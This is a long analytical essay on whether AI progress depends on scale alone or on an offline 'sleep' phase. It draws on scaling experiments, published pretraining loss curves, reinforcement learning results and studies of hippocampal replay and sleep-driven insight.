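The most practical objection is that a model doesn't need to change its weights if it can keep its experience in a very long context window, or write it down and look it up later. A good technical reason to prefer the window is that it holds far more information about each token than the weights do. Patel calculated that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model retains about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but holds about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory.

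A model can have every fact it needs in its prompt and still fail to combine them. The best of the three models that Detkov and colleagues tested linked three facts 99 percent of the time, but linked six only 29 percent of the time. The researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning, which would probably have helped a great deal, so the result shows a limit on quick answers more than on long context.

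The best evidence for stored notes comes from *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" may be unable to say who taught Aristotle, although it easily reverses the relation when the sentence is in its prompt. In the paper's experiments, ordinary models almost always failed such tests, while models that also received the relevant training document, mixed with irrelevant ones, did very well. But the models had to learn how to use retrieved documents, and they scored only about 12 percent when no document in the training material showed a relation in both directions. Retrieval also helped agents find new goals in mazes, but they still did far worse than on familiar goals.

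Lampinen and colleagues always included the right document among those supplied, so they did not test the hardest part of using notes, which is finding the relevant ones. For example, a school kitchen's AI assistant might have one note that 60 fresh rolls arrive on Thursday and another that Class 4 will be at a farm that day. If the cook asks what is coming on Thursday, a search for deliveries finds the rolls but misses the farm trip. If nobody asks, the assistant doesn't search at all. The assistant could warn the cook to order fewer rolls if it compared the two notes during an offline pass.

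In an offline phase, a system has to predict which questions the facts it has will be needed for, while a search made on request starts from a known question and looks for the relevant facts. Lampinen and colleagues consider retrieval more flexible for this reason, but they expect retrieval and offline processing to complement each other, because work done in advance doesn't depend on finding the right memory later.

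The objection that stored notes can replace a sleep phase applies only to systems that leave their notes alone until a request arrives. A system that rewrites its notes between sessions is already doing offline processing, and the remaining disagreement is whether to keep the results in text or in weights.

An experiment could settle much of this. Two copies of one model would receive the same months of experience and the same total compute. The first would keep everything in searchable notes and spend all its compute on requests, with full reasoning and unlimited searches. The second would spend part of its compute reviewing the notes between requests. The test would include questions that share no obvious words with the notes needed to answer them, and situations like the farm trip, where the system has to give a warning without being asked. Researchers would then repeat the experiment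 with larger and larger collections of notes, since the right note gets harder to find as the collection grows. If the first copy answered the questions as well as the second, retrieval would be enough for them. It could match the second on unprompted warnings only if some request happened to bring the right notes together.

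## The view that offline processing is one use of compute

In that experiment, both copies get the same compute but use it differently. Some people see the whole dispute this way and think nobody has to choose between scale and offline processing, because an offline phase is one way to use more compute.

Sutton's essay, the one defenders of scale quote most often, supports this view. He discusses search as well as learning, and compares learning by self-play to search because both let a program use enormous amounts of computation. Replaying old text and training on text a model wrote itself also use computation in place of new human text, which is attractive when that text is scarce. According to estimates cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent.

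### What the extra compute buys

Training on the same text again is a simple form of replay. In their fixed-text experiments, Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, because it overfitted. They prevented this by raising weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to about 30 times its normal level. Loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated minimum of 3.43. Combining many separately trained models of 300 million parameters lowered the estimated minimum to 3.27. They estimate that ordinary training, with any amount of compute, would need about five times as much text to match their best combination of methods. *q0* (2026) extends this approach to hundreds of passes over the same text, producing a series of models that each build on the one before.

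*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) treats self-written text, which a model generates for training, as another way to use compute. The method keeps the human text fixed and estimates how low the loss could go if a model wrote an unlimited amount of additional text. The two kinds of text have to be mixed in the right proportion, because too much self-written text can crowd out the human text and make the model overfit to its own writing.

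Offline work on a single document can also improve with more compute. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin and colleagues had models prepare notes before a question arrived. More preparation improved results by up to 13 percent on one set of mathematics problems and up to 18 percent on a set of competition problems, with similar compute used when answering. On the first set, the gains were largest for harder problems and stronger models. But adding more sets of notes soon stopped helping, and five generally worked better than ten.

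*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a sleep phase as an alternative to enlarging the model. Bigger models learn faster from the text in their context window, but they use more compute every time someone runs them. The paper's model instead pauses after every 256 tokens and goes over them again, which improves its internal record of the text. On unfamiliar code, a model that made two passes in total needed 2.1 times less context to predict as well as one that made a single pass. Doubling the passes to four raised this only to 2.4 times.

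Four passes also take about four times as much training compute, and the paper doesn't compare its models at equal compute. Its scores on short standard tests allow a rough comparison. Training the ordinary model on three times as much text, which takes about three times the compute, raised its average score from 59.0 to 62.3 percent. The model trained with sleep, which took about four times the compute, scored 58.6 percent. These tests are too short to trigger a sleep, so they don't measure how well sleep works on long texts. They do show that a developer who uses the extra compute for sleep gives up knowledge the model could have gained from more text.

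The timing of the computation seems to matter too. Lee and colleagues compared their design with models that used about the same training compute but made the extra passes for every token they wrote. Those models did better early in a text but worse later. With four passes, they also took nearly four times as long to write. The researchers suspect that passes made while writing have to help with both the next word and the rest of the text, whereas passes made during sleep can be devoted to preparing for what comes later. The models in this comparison had only about 230 million parameters.

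### Whether a newly invented phase counts as scale

If someone had to invent the offline phase, then scaling up the existing method was not enough. In a small example from Kim and colleagues, extra compute eventually made models worse under the old settings, and it helped again only after the method changed. Behrouz and colleagues argue for a bigger change, in which a model alternates between waking and sleeping for as long as it operates, instead of being trained first and then used.

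Sutskever raised the same difficulty in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a conversation with Patel. To him, scaling meant a particular recipe, which companies liked because they knew that more data and compute would give a better model. He asked about an entirely new way to train models: "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

Amodei told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that clever new techniques matter very little compared with a short list of ingredients, one of which is a training goal that can use ever more compute. He counts both text prediction and reinforcement learning as such goals. He says that Anthropic sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, with scores on many tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. A sleep phase that scaled the same way would fit his hypothesis easily.

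Much of the disagreement is about speed. Lee and colleagues reported in May 2026 that ordinary models failed their reasoning tasks under a fixed training budget, but they did not rule out success with unlimited data and compute. Sutskever makes a similar concession about value functions, which estimate partway through an attempt how well it is going. He expects them to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks it could achieve the same things more slowly without them.

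How much more slowly a developer progresses without the invention depends on how the invention changes the scaling curve. With the 2022 constants, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^−0.15, where C is compute. Suppose that a sleep phase makes each unit of compute five times as effective. The phase would save money, but a developer without it could always catch up by buying five times as much compute, and might find that simpler. Suppose instead that the phase changes the exponent from −0.15 to −0.20. Once its users have increased their compute a thousandfold, a developer without it needs ten times as much compute as they have. After a millionfold increase, the developer needs 100 times as much, and the old recipe eventually becomes unaffordable. Nobody has yet measured sleep over a wide enough range to tell which of these effects it has.

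Sutton's own position is harder to classify. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he welcomes sophisticated algorithms as long as they improve with computation. He considers language models both a good and a bad example of his lesson, because they made huge scaling possible but depend on a limited supply of human writing.

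But Sutton also says that learning is "not a special phase", and he wants it to continue whenever a system acts. He thinks catastrophic forgetting can be cured by giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most barely change with each new example, and by regularly adding new units with random weights. The bitter lesson is also a reason not to copy sleep merely because brains need it. Yet he and Javed want an agent to learn its own model of the world, use it to imagine and plan, and keep its knowledge coherent as that knowledge changes. Advocates of an offline phase expect similar benefits from it, but Sutton hopes to get them from a system that never stops learning.

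### The view that both are insufficient

Other researchers think larger models and sleep phases would both leave out something essential, but they disagree about what it is. A July 2026 survey in Transformer describes several who have started companies to pursue their own answers.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which model how the world responds to actions. His JEPA design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. He envisions pairing it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, also builds world models. David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to develop systems that learn from experience and play rather than by imitating human data. Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs wants to join language models to symbolic reasoning. He compares a language model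 to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some small holes.

The evidence on world models is mixed. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But other researchers trained models to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York and found that the models' internal maps contained impossible routes. So a model can predict text very well whether or not it accurately represents what the text describes.

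*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) argues that models lack the basic grasp of objects, space and other people that children acquire before they can read. It cites tests in which GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding intentions but failed badly at working out how a scene looks to someone standing elsewhere, which children can do at about three. Larger models did no better on that task, though GPT-4o is now an old model. The paper proposes generating suitable training data on a large scale, so it doesn't reject scaling altogether. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) goes further, listing 23 requirements and arguing that neither scaling nor any single change in design could meet them all.

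Some of these proposals overlap with offline processing. An agent with a world model can simulate actions before taking them, and Silver's systems would produce their own training material. Cao, like Behrouz and colleagues, objects to weights that stay fixed after training. The disagreement is about what a system needs before offline processing can help. For example, a robot that has never handled a glass has no experience of glass to process during a sleep phase.

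Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 percent. Marblestone suggested to Transformer that a scaled-up model might invent a way to keep learning, "because it's a researcher", although he doubts this will happen soon. If it did, scale would have been enough to find the missing method, but the method would still be needed.

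### Where the predictions differ

Supporters of any of these views can explain almost any success afterwards, so it is more useful to work out in advance what each view implies. Few of them have made explicit predictions on these five questions, so the table shows what their arguments seem to imply.

| Question | Scale is enough | An offline phase is missing | Offline work is one use of compute | Something else is missing |
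|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old recipe keep paying? | Yes, on unfamiliar tasks too | Loss falls, but separate facts stay unconnected | Yes, but other uses of compute pay better | Loss falls, but the same gaps remain |
| Does a sleep phase still help as models grow? | The benefit fades | The benefit lasts or grows | Yes, while it beats other uses at equal cost | A little, without closing the gaps |
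| Can generated states teach anything new? | Little that more data would not | Yes | Yes, if something can check them | Only with real experience or a sound world model |
| Does recombination yield discoveries? | Few that a larger model would miss | Yes, including ones nobody asked for | Yes, and more with more compute | Rarely beyond existing concepts |
| Do contradictions persist in larger models? | They fade | Yes, until the system reviews them | They fade with more checking | Yes, without explicit logic or feedback from the world |

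Amodei has made the clearest forecast about the old recipe. Patel asked him when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes, and in February 2026 Amodei guessed one to three years. He thinks broad training and long context windows may provide most of the ability needed without any learning on the job, although Anthropic is working on such learning too. If such an editor arrives with frozen weights and no offline phase, the argument from amnesia will be much weaker. The claim that scale is enough will look weaker if every successful version rewrites its memory between sessions. A further fall in pretraining loss would not settle the question, because all four views allow for it.

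The evidence on sleep in larger models is mixed. Bigger models already learn faster from context, so they may have less to gain, but Lin and colleagues found that offline preparation helped stronger models most. The largest model in Lee and colleagues' November experiments has 1.2 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, is more than 2,000 times as large. A proper test would compare spending the same amount of compute on a larger model, more text, or sleep, and repeat the comparison at several model sizes to see whether the advantage of sleep grows or shrinks.

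It matters who designs the generated states. Sutton calls today's synthetic data "a big mistake", and Javed explains that people still have to decide which data is good. In his example of a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does, experts would have to work out what useful practice looks like before the drone could train on it. Both accept training in a simulator that the agent itself builds and corrects. A fair test would therefore count the human help and check whether the system keeps improving after its engineers stop designing problems for it.

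The case for recombination also needs a comparison. Suppose a system pairs stored ideas at random for a month and finds a cheaper way to desalinate water. This would be evidence for an offline phase only if the same model, given the same compute and simply asked for cheaper methods, did not find it.

Contradictions are the hardest to test, because predicting text well doesn't require consistency. The web contains both sides of many disputes, and a good predictor must be able to continue either. A larger model could have a much lower loss and still contradict itself. Researchers would have to look at models' own assertions and actions as well as their loss. They could teach models of several sizes that a bridge is closed to lorries and, in a separate document, that a haulage firm sends its lorries over it every morning. Then they could ask each model to plan the firm's deliveries and see whether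 the larger ones detect the contradiction without a hint.

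## What progress from 2022 to 2026 shows about scale

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess whether scaling up pretraining still worked, because the leading laboratories kept their pretraining losses secret. Pachocki then published OpenAI's figures, even though they showed competitors where the company stood. Twelve days later, Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. Pachocki hopes that laboratories will use loss as a common measure when they agree on limits to AI development.

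### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI tested 13 base models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training. Base models have been pretrained but have not gone through reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). An unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which is in effect the number of equally likely tokens each model was choosing among.

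Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it. On these lines, the total drop was roughly 0.07 from the end of 2022 to February 2026, and 0.12 in the next nine months. Even without the unreleased model, the second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

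Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, despite coming nearly three years apart. The exception in those years was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was about the same as that of the much later GPT-5.5. So enlarging the model lowered the loss when OpenAI tried it. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

Part of the bend could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the company may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens raise the loss per token because each one contains more text to predict. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer, a model with a loss of 0.90 would score 0.945 without predicting the code any worse, which would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's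 shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

Ord has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this on 19 open models, using web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all more recent than the models' training data. Models that predicted one kind of text well also tended to predict the others well. This weakens Ord's objection, although Ivanov couldn't test the closed models in OpenAI's graph.

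If the bend is real, it is larger than a scaling law would predict. When a developer multiplies compute by the same factor every year, the loss falls by slightly less each time. To make the loss fall seven times faster, the developer needs at least seven years of that growth in one year. If OpenAI's effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had been growing 1.5 times a year, it would now have to grow 17 times a year (1.5⁷). If it had been tripling each year, it would now have to grow almost 2,200 times a year, which no company can do. Either OpenAI's pretraining had been progressing unusually slowly, or something besides compute has helped a great deal.

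### Why the loss began to fall faster

Of the possible explanations, only more compute would fully support the strict claim that scale alone is enough. However, Davidson (2026) observes in *Updates from METR report* that compute growth has not accelerated. A single company such as OpenAI could still have done larger pretraining runs by moving compute from other uses.

Anthropic's recent models seem to have needed less compute than people thought. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That upper bound is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Better methods may therefore explain more of the progress than outsiders had assumed, though McCandlish's figure doesn't show how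 quickly Anthropic's compute grew.

The best available measurement of how much better methods contribute comes from small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest compute budget, better text had the same effect as 12.0 times more compute, and better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little less than twice as efficient each year.

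That budget was 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of McCandlish's limit, so the proportions may differ in the largest models. The result still counts against the view that scale alone is enough, because the strict version of that view doesn't include the quality of the text. Selecting text by hand-written rules is hard to reconcile even with the loose version, because those rules are a form of the human insight that Sutton expects to lose out.

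gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the timing has a less exciting explanation, which is that OpenAI released a backlog of improvements all at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research. According to gw, it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. Fixing the problem would have let it apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and use its spare compute for several larger runs. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a very large run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

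If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the recent rate. From GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, the loss fell by about 0.26 in four years, or 0.065 a year. That is three times the earlier rate but less than half the recent one.

Anthropic's loss curve allows a partial check of gw's account. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that its shape can be compared with that of OpenAI's curve, but its height cannot, because the companies measured different data in different units. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference may come from the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account, because a company without a backlog should show a weaker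 bend in its curve. But OpenAI's backlog cannot explain why Anthropic's loss would have fallen faster at all.

AI-assisted research could have helped both companies. Davidson describes a loop in which more capable models do more research, which produces still more capable models. He thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't prevented this so far. It could later, especially if some of the best methods only show their value in very large training runs. Davidson also attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same effort.

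In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist thinks reinforcement learning may explain more than that. OpenAI's scores on a broad capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. People have credited the second change to coding agents, but agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first. A simpler explanation would be that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. However, this argument is about capability scores, while OpenAI's loss figures measure a stage of training before reinforcement learning.

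Gains from the larger runs in the backlog support the case for scale alone, but gains from the two years of research or the better text don't. AI-assisted research is harder to classify, because if models became good researchers by being bigger, scale would deserve some of the credit for the methods they found. The public figures don't separate these contributions, so the steep fall since February shows that pretraining still has room to improve, but not that size produced the improvement.

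### What reinforcement learning added

OpenAI's models improved quickly for most of the period when their pretraining loss was flat. The clearest example is the improvement from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to o3, released in 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Epoch AI's index, a similar scale that combines many tests into one number, gives o3 about 147. That two-point difference matters little compared with the 22-point gap between the models.

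Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best available score rises by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point difference between the two models equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier, with almost no change in how well the underlying model predicts text. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's scores kept rising after o3, and Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, at 155. By then, the company's pretraining loss had still barely changed since GPT-4.

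Ivanov found a similar effect in 19 models from several developers, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. If two models have the same loss, the formula predicts that one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the improvement (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75) did not depend on lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this figure holds for the leading closed models.

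These comparisons contradict the strict claim that scale alone has driven progress, but they don't show that reinforcement learning could have produced that progress without a strong base model. Nobody would expect the same training to turn GPT-2 into o3. Pachocki's view that later methods mostly harness what pretraining creates is compatible with a 22-point gain, if GPT-4o already had the ability but couldn't use it well. To test this, researchers would have to give identical reinforcement learning to base models with different losses and compare how capable each one becomes.

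It is also unclear whether to credit the improvement to scale or to offline processing, because reinforcement learning counts as scaling in the loose sense and also comes close to the definition of offline processing. The comparison supports offline work before release, but it gives no evidence about a sleep phase afterward, since o3 does not go through anything like reinforcement learning once people are using it.

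### Why loss and capability scores diverge

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was lead author on the 2020 scaling laws work, so he has no obvious reason to play down pretraining loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls this loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning hardly changed the loss but greatly increased capabilities on Epoch AI's index and other measures.

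A model can also be more capable than its loss suggests. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it assigns every Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. No company would build this model by accident, but a model might realistically predict the layout and comments of a codebase badly while understanding what the programs do.

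Capabilities began improving faster while OpenAI's loss was still nearly flat. Epoch AI tested for this acceleration by fitting several curves to past scores and checking which best predicted scores it had left out. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. When OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change.

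On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Suppose two models have the same loss and no limit on how much they can write. If one keeps finding and correcting its mistakes for 50,000 tokens while the other starts repeating itself after 2,000, the first will score much higher on hard problems. The researchers think the relative contributions of better prediction and better use of tokens to OpenAI's models have varied over time. The indices allow flexible use of tokens, so they reflect both.

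On this account, the indices could have kept a steady pace because one source of improvement took over as the other slowed. This is a hypothesis, and METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Alternatively, developers may need several months of further training to turn a better base model into better answers. The indices may also miss improvements at the top, where few tests are hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

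If a lower loss translated directly into intelligence, a sevenfold change in how fast loss fell should have left some trace in the capability scores, but their trend didn't bend. The lower loss may still have helped, since the scores might have slowed down without it. At Anthropic, loss and capability have recently moved together. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models, and the one from November has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

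None of this lets people predict a model's abilities from its loss, which Gwern had hoped would become possible. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. People can now match each loss to the abilities that came with it, but only after those abilities have appeared.

### The discoveries of 2026

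On 5 December 2026, Techkoll reported OpenAI's announcement that an AI model had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture said that every smooth four-dimensional space that can be bent and stretched into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, without creases. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could in 2025, that language models know an enormous amount but have discovered nothing, which was the puzzle behind Gwern's daydreaming loop.

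A single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim like this, but a machine can't find and confirm one just by trying a great many cases. Someone also has to prove that a candidate really is a counterexample by ruling out every smooth way of turning it into a sphere. There are infinitely many such ways, so no computer can check them one by one. A system that could only rearrange what people have already written would be unlikely to produce such a proof.

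Such discoveries are much harder to interpret as evidence about scale. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's graph that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an unreleased model with the same pretraining, solved "NS", presumably the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. If so, the model that solved it had one of the lowest losses on the graph, as a supporter of scale would expect. But like every leading model of 2026, it had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what better prediction achieved by itself.

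Whether these models used anything like an offline phase depends on how their developers trained and ran them. A model might have reasoned its way to a proof in one very long answer, which would be ordinary computation during a request. Many copies might have tried different approaches and shared notes, which would be offline processing only if the system reworked the notes between attempts and kept the result. Or the developer might have trained the model on its own attempts at related problems, so that later attempts began with better weights. The proof alone wouldn't show which method was used. No clear public evidence connects these discoveries with an offline phase, so supporters of offline processing can't cite them as successes without knowing more about the method.

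These results weaken the argument that a sleep phase is necessary for discovery, if the models' weights were frozen while they worked. But the problems were famous, so solving them doesn't answer Gwern's question about connections that nobody asks for. Someone looking for unprompted discoveries would have to count useful results on questions that had never appeared in print, and even deciding which ones qualify would be difficult.

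### AI research on AI

Lorica writes that Pachocki thinks AI could bring a similar burst of progress in training methods as early as 2027. Success in mathematics is only weak evidence for this forecast, because research on training methods gives much poorer feedback than mathematics does.

A proof checker can show definitively whether a proof is valid, usually quickly and with little compute, but there is no equivalent check for a new training method. The model has to run an experiment, assess whether a small improvement is due to chance, and estimate whether it would hold in a larger run. Each experiment uses part of the budget, so the model cannot try thousands of ideas and keep the best.

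Davidson is more optimistic about what models can do. After reading a METR report in November 2026, he concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and that full automation was closer. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute, but expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even without continued acceleration. He estimates that AI has already doubled the speed of progress, but models could do this by saving researchers time on writing code and running experiments, so the estimate doesn't show that models can invent training methods.

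Supporters of an offline phase could argue that it should help with this kind of work, since a person who spends months on failed experiments gradually gets a sense of what is worth trying. That guess is plausible, but more training on research tasks before release might give a model the same judgement.

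## What sleep research shows about memory and insight

AI progress so far provides little direct evidence about offline processing, so supporters of the idea rely heavily on a comparison with the brain. They argue that brains replay memories during sleep, that this replay produces knowledge waking experience wouldn't, and that machines that learn in a similar way will need a process like it.

### A fast store and a slow one

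Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. A patient may remember a childhood address and forget having moved house last month. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains this with two memory stores. The hippocampus records a new experience quickly. It later reactivates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where each reactivation slightly changes the connections between neurons. Eventually a person can recall the experience without the hippocampus.

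The argument for a slow store comes from artificial neural networks. McClelland and colleagues argued that such a network can learn what its experiences have in common only if it is trained on each one gradually, interleaved with the others. Learning one thing on its own and quickly causes catastrophic forgetting. *EPS mid-career prize* (2024), a review of how people learn words, gives the example of a trained speech-recognition network that would lose other words if it quickly learned a new one.

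A toy network with three weights shows how this happens. It judges whether an animal flies by adding up the weights of the animal's features, where a total of 1 means yes and −1 means no. Being small has a weight of 0.5, having feathers 0.5 and swimming 0. A robin is small and has feathers, so it correctly scores 1. A penguin has feathers and swims, so it scores 0.5 when it should score −1. If the network now trains only on the penguin until it scores −1, the weight for feathers falls to −0.25 and the weight for swimming to −0.75. The penguin's score is now right, but the robin's has dropped to 0.25. If the training instead alternates between the two birds in small steps, the weights settle at 1 for being small, 0 for feathers and −1 for swimming. Both scores are then right, and the network no longer counts feathers as evidence of flight.

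New knowledge doesn't always need this slow treatment. A blackbird, also small and feathered, would get the right score immediately. Similarly, *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes evidence that the neocortex can quickly absorb memories that fit existing knowledge. The paper also discusses a rival account, multiple trace theory, in which retrieving a memory makes the hippocampus store it again. Some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life.

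The theory requires interleaving, but not necessarily during sleep. Researchers first found replay in sleeping rats and later in waking ones, according to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*.

### Replay of routes that rats never ran

Researchers can detect replay in rats by recording place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs through a maze, its place cells fire in an order that traces its route. When it rests, the cells often fire in the same order again, but within a fraction of a second.

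If replay only copied experience, it would be useful for consolidating memories but couldn't produce anything new. Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Hippocampal replay is not a simple function of experience*, using a T-shaped maze with a return loop on each side. The rats ran up the central arm, turned left or right, and followed that loop back to the start. According to *Reactivation, Replay, and Preplay*, the rats had to run the left loop in some blocks of trials, the right loop in others, and alternate in the rest. So a rat had always run one part of the maze more recently than another.

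Replay didn't favour the routes that the rats had run most recently or most often. Some sequences traced a shortcut from the left arm to the right arm. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* explains that no rat had ever taken this shortcut, because the animals always entered either side from the central arm. Gupta and colleagues concluded that replay covers every physically available path and may help maintain a mental map.

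Other experiments have found similar activity before a rat takes a route. In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015), Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues recorded sequences for a rewarded part of a maze that the rats could see but had not yet visited. In *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning*, replay represented an efficient path before the rats began to use it. The researchers also found that the rats needed replay to settle into the improved route, which is stronger evidence than a correlation.

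These findings are good evidence that brains recombine experience, but weaker evidence that this needs a sleep phase. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) notes that rats in the Gupta experiment replayed the opposite arm while they were awake and collecting a reward, so they needed only a pause. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) proposes that the brain picks each step of a replay by a simple rule, which favours strong memories and similar ones and avoids those it has just replayed. This rule can produce sequences the animal never experienced, without a plan or anything like imagination.

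The shortcut also joins two familiar places in the same maze. This resembles linking two newly learned facts, which Balesni and colleagues' language models failed to do. Gwern's daydreaming loop is meant to find connections between distant subjects, but a rat's shortcut is little evidence that replay can do that.

### Whether sleep produces insight

The best-known human evidence comes from a number puzzle with a hidden shortcut. People see a string of eight digits, each 1, 4 or 9. They combine the first two digits, then combine the result with the third digit, and so on to the end of the string. Two equal digits give the same digit, and two different ones give the remaining digit. For example, the string 11449494 gives the results 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9, and the last result is the answer. Participants aren't told that the last three results are always the previous three in reverse order. This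 means the second result is always the answer, so anyone who notices the pattern can stop there.

*Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) reviews the original sleep experiment, which Wagner and colleagues published in 2004. Three groups of 22 students did 90 of these puzzles, took an eight-hour break and then did up to 300 more. Thirteen of those who slept during the break found the shortcut, compared with five of those who stayed awake overnight and five of those who stayed awake during the day, a difference of only eight people. Two other groups of 20 worked without a long break, one in the evening and one in the morning after sleeping. Five people in each found the shortcut, so the sleepers' advantage didn't come just from feeling fresh.

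In the team's later work, the benefit appeared in people whose response times showed that they had already picked up the pattern without being aware of it, and it depended on deep, slow-wave sleep. This suggests that sleep helps to make half-learned knowledge explicit. The pattern was present in every puzzle, so sleep didn't supply it.

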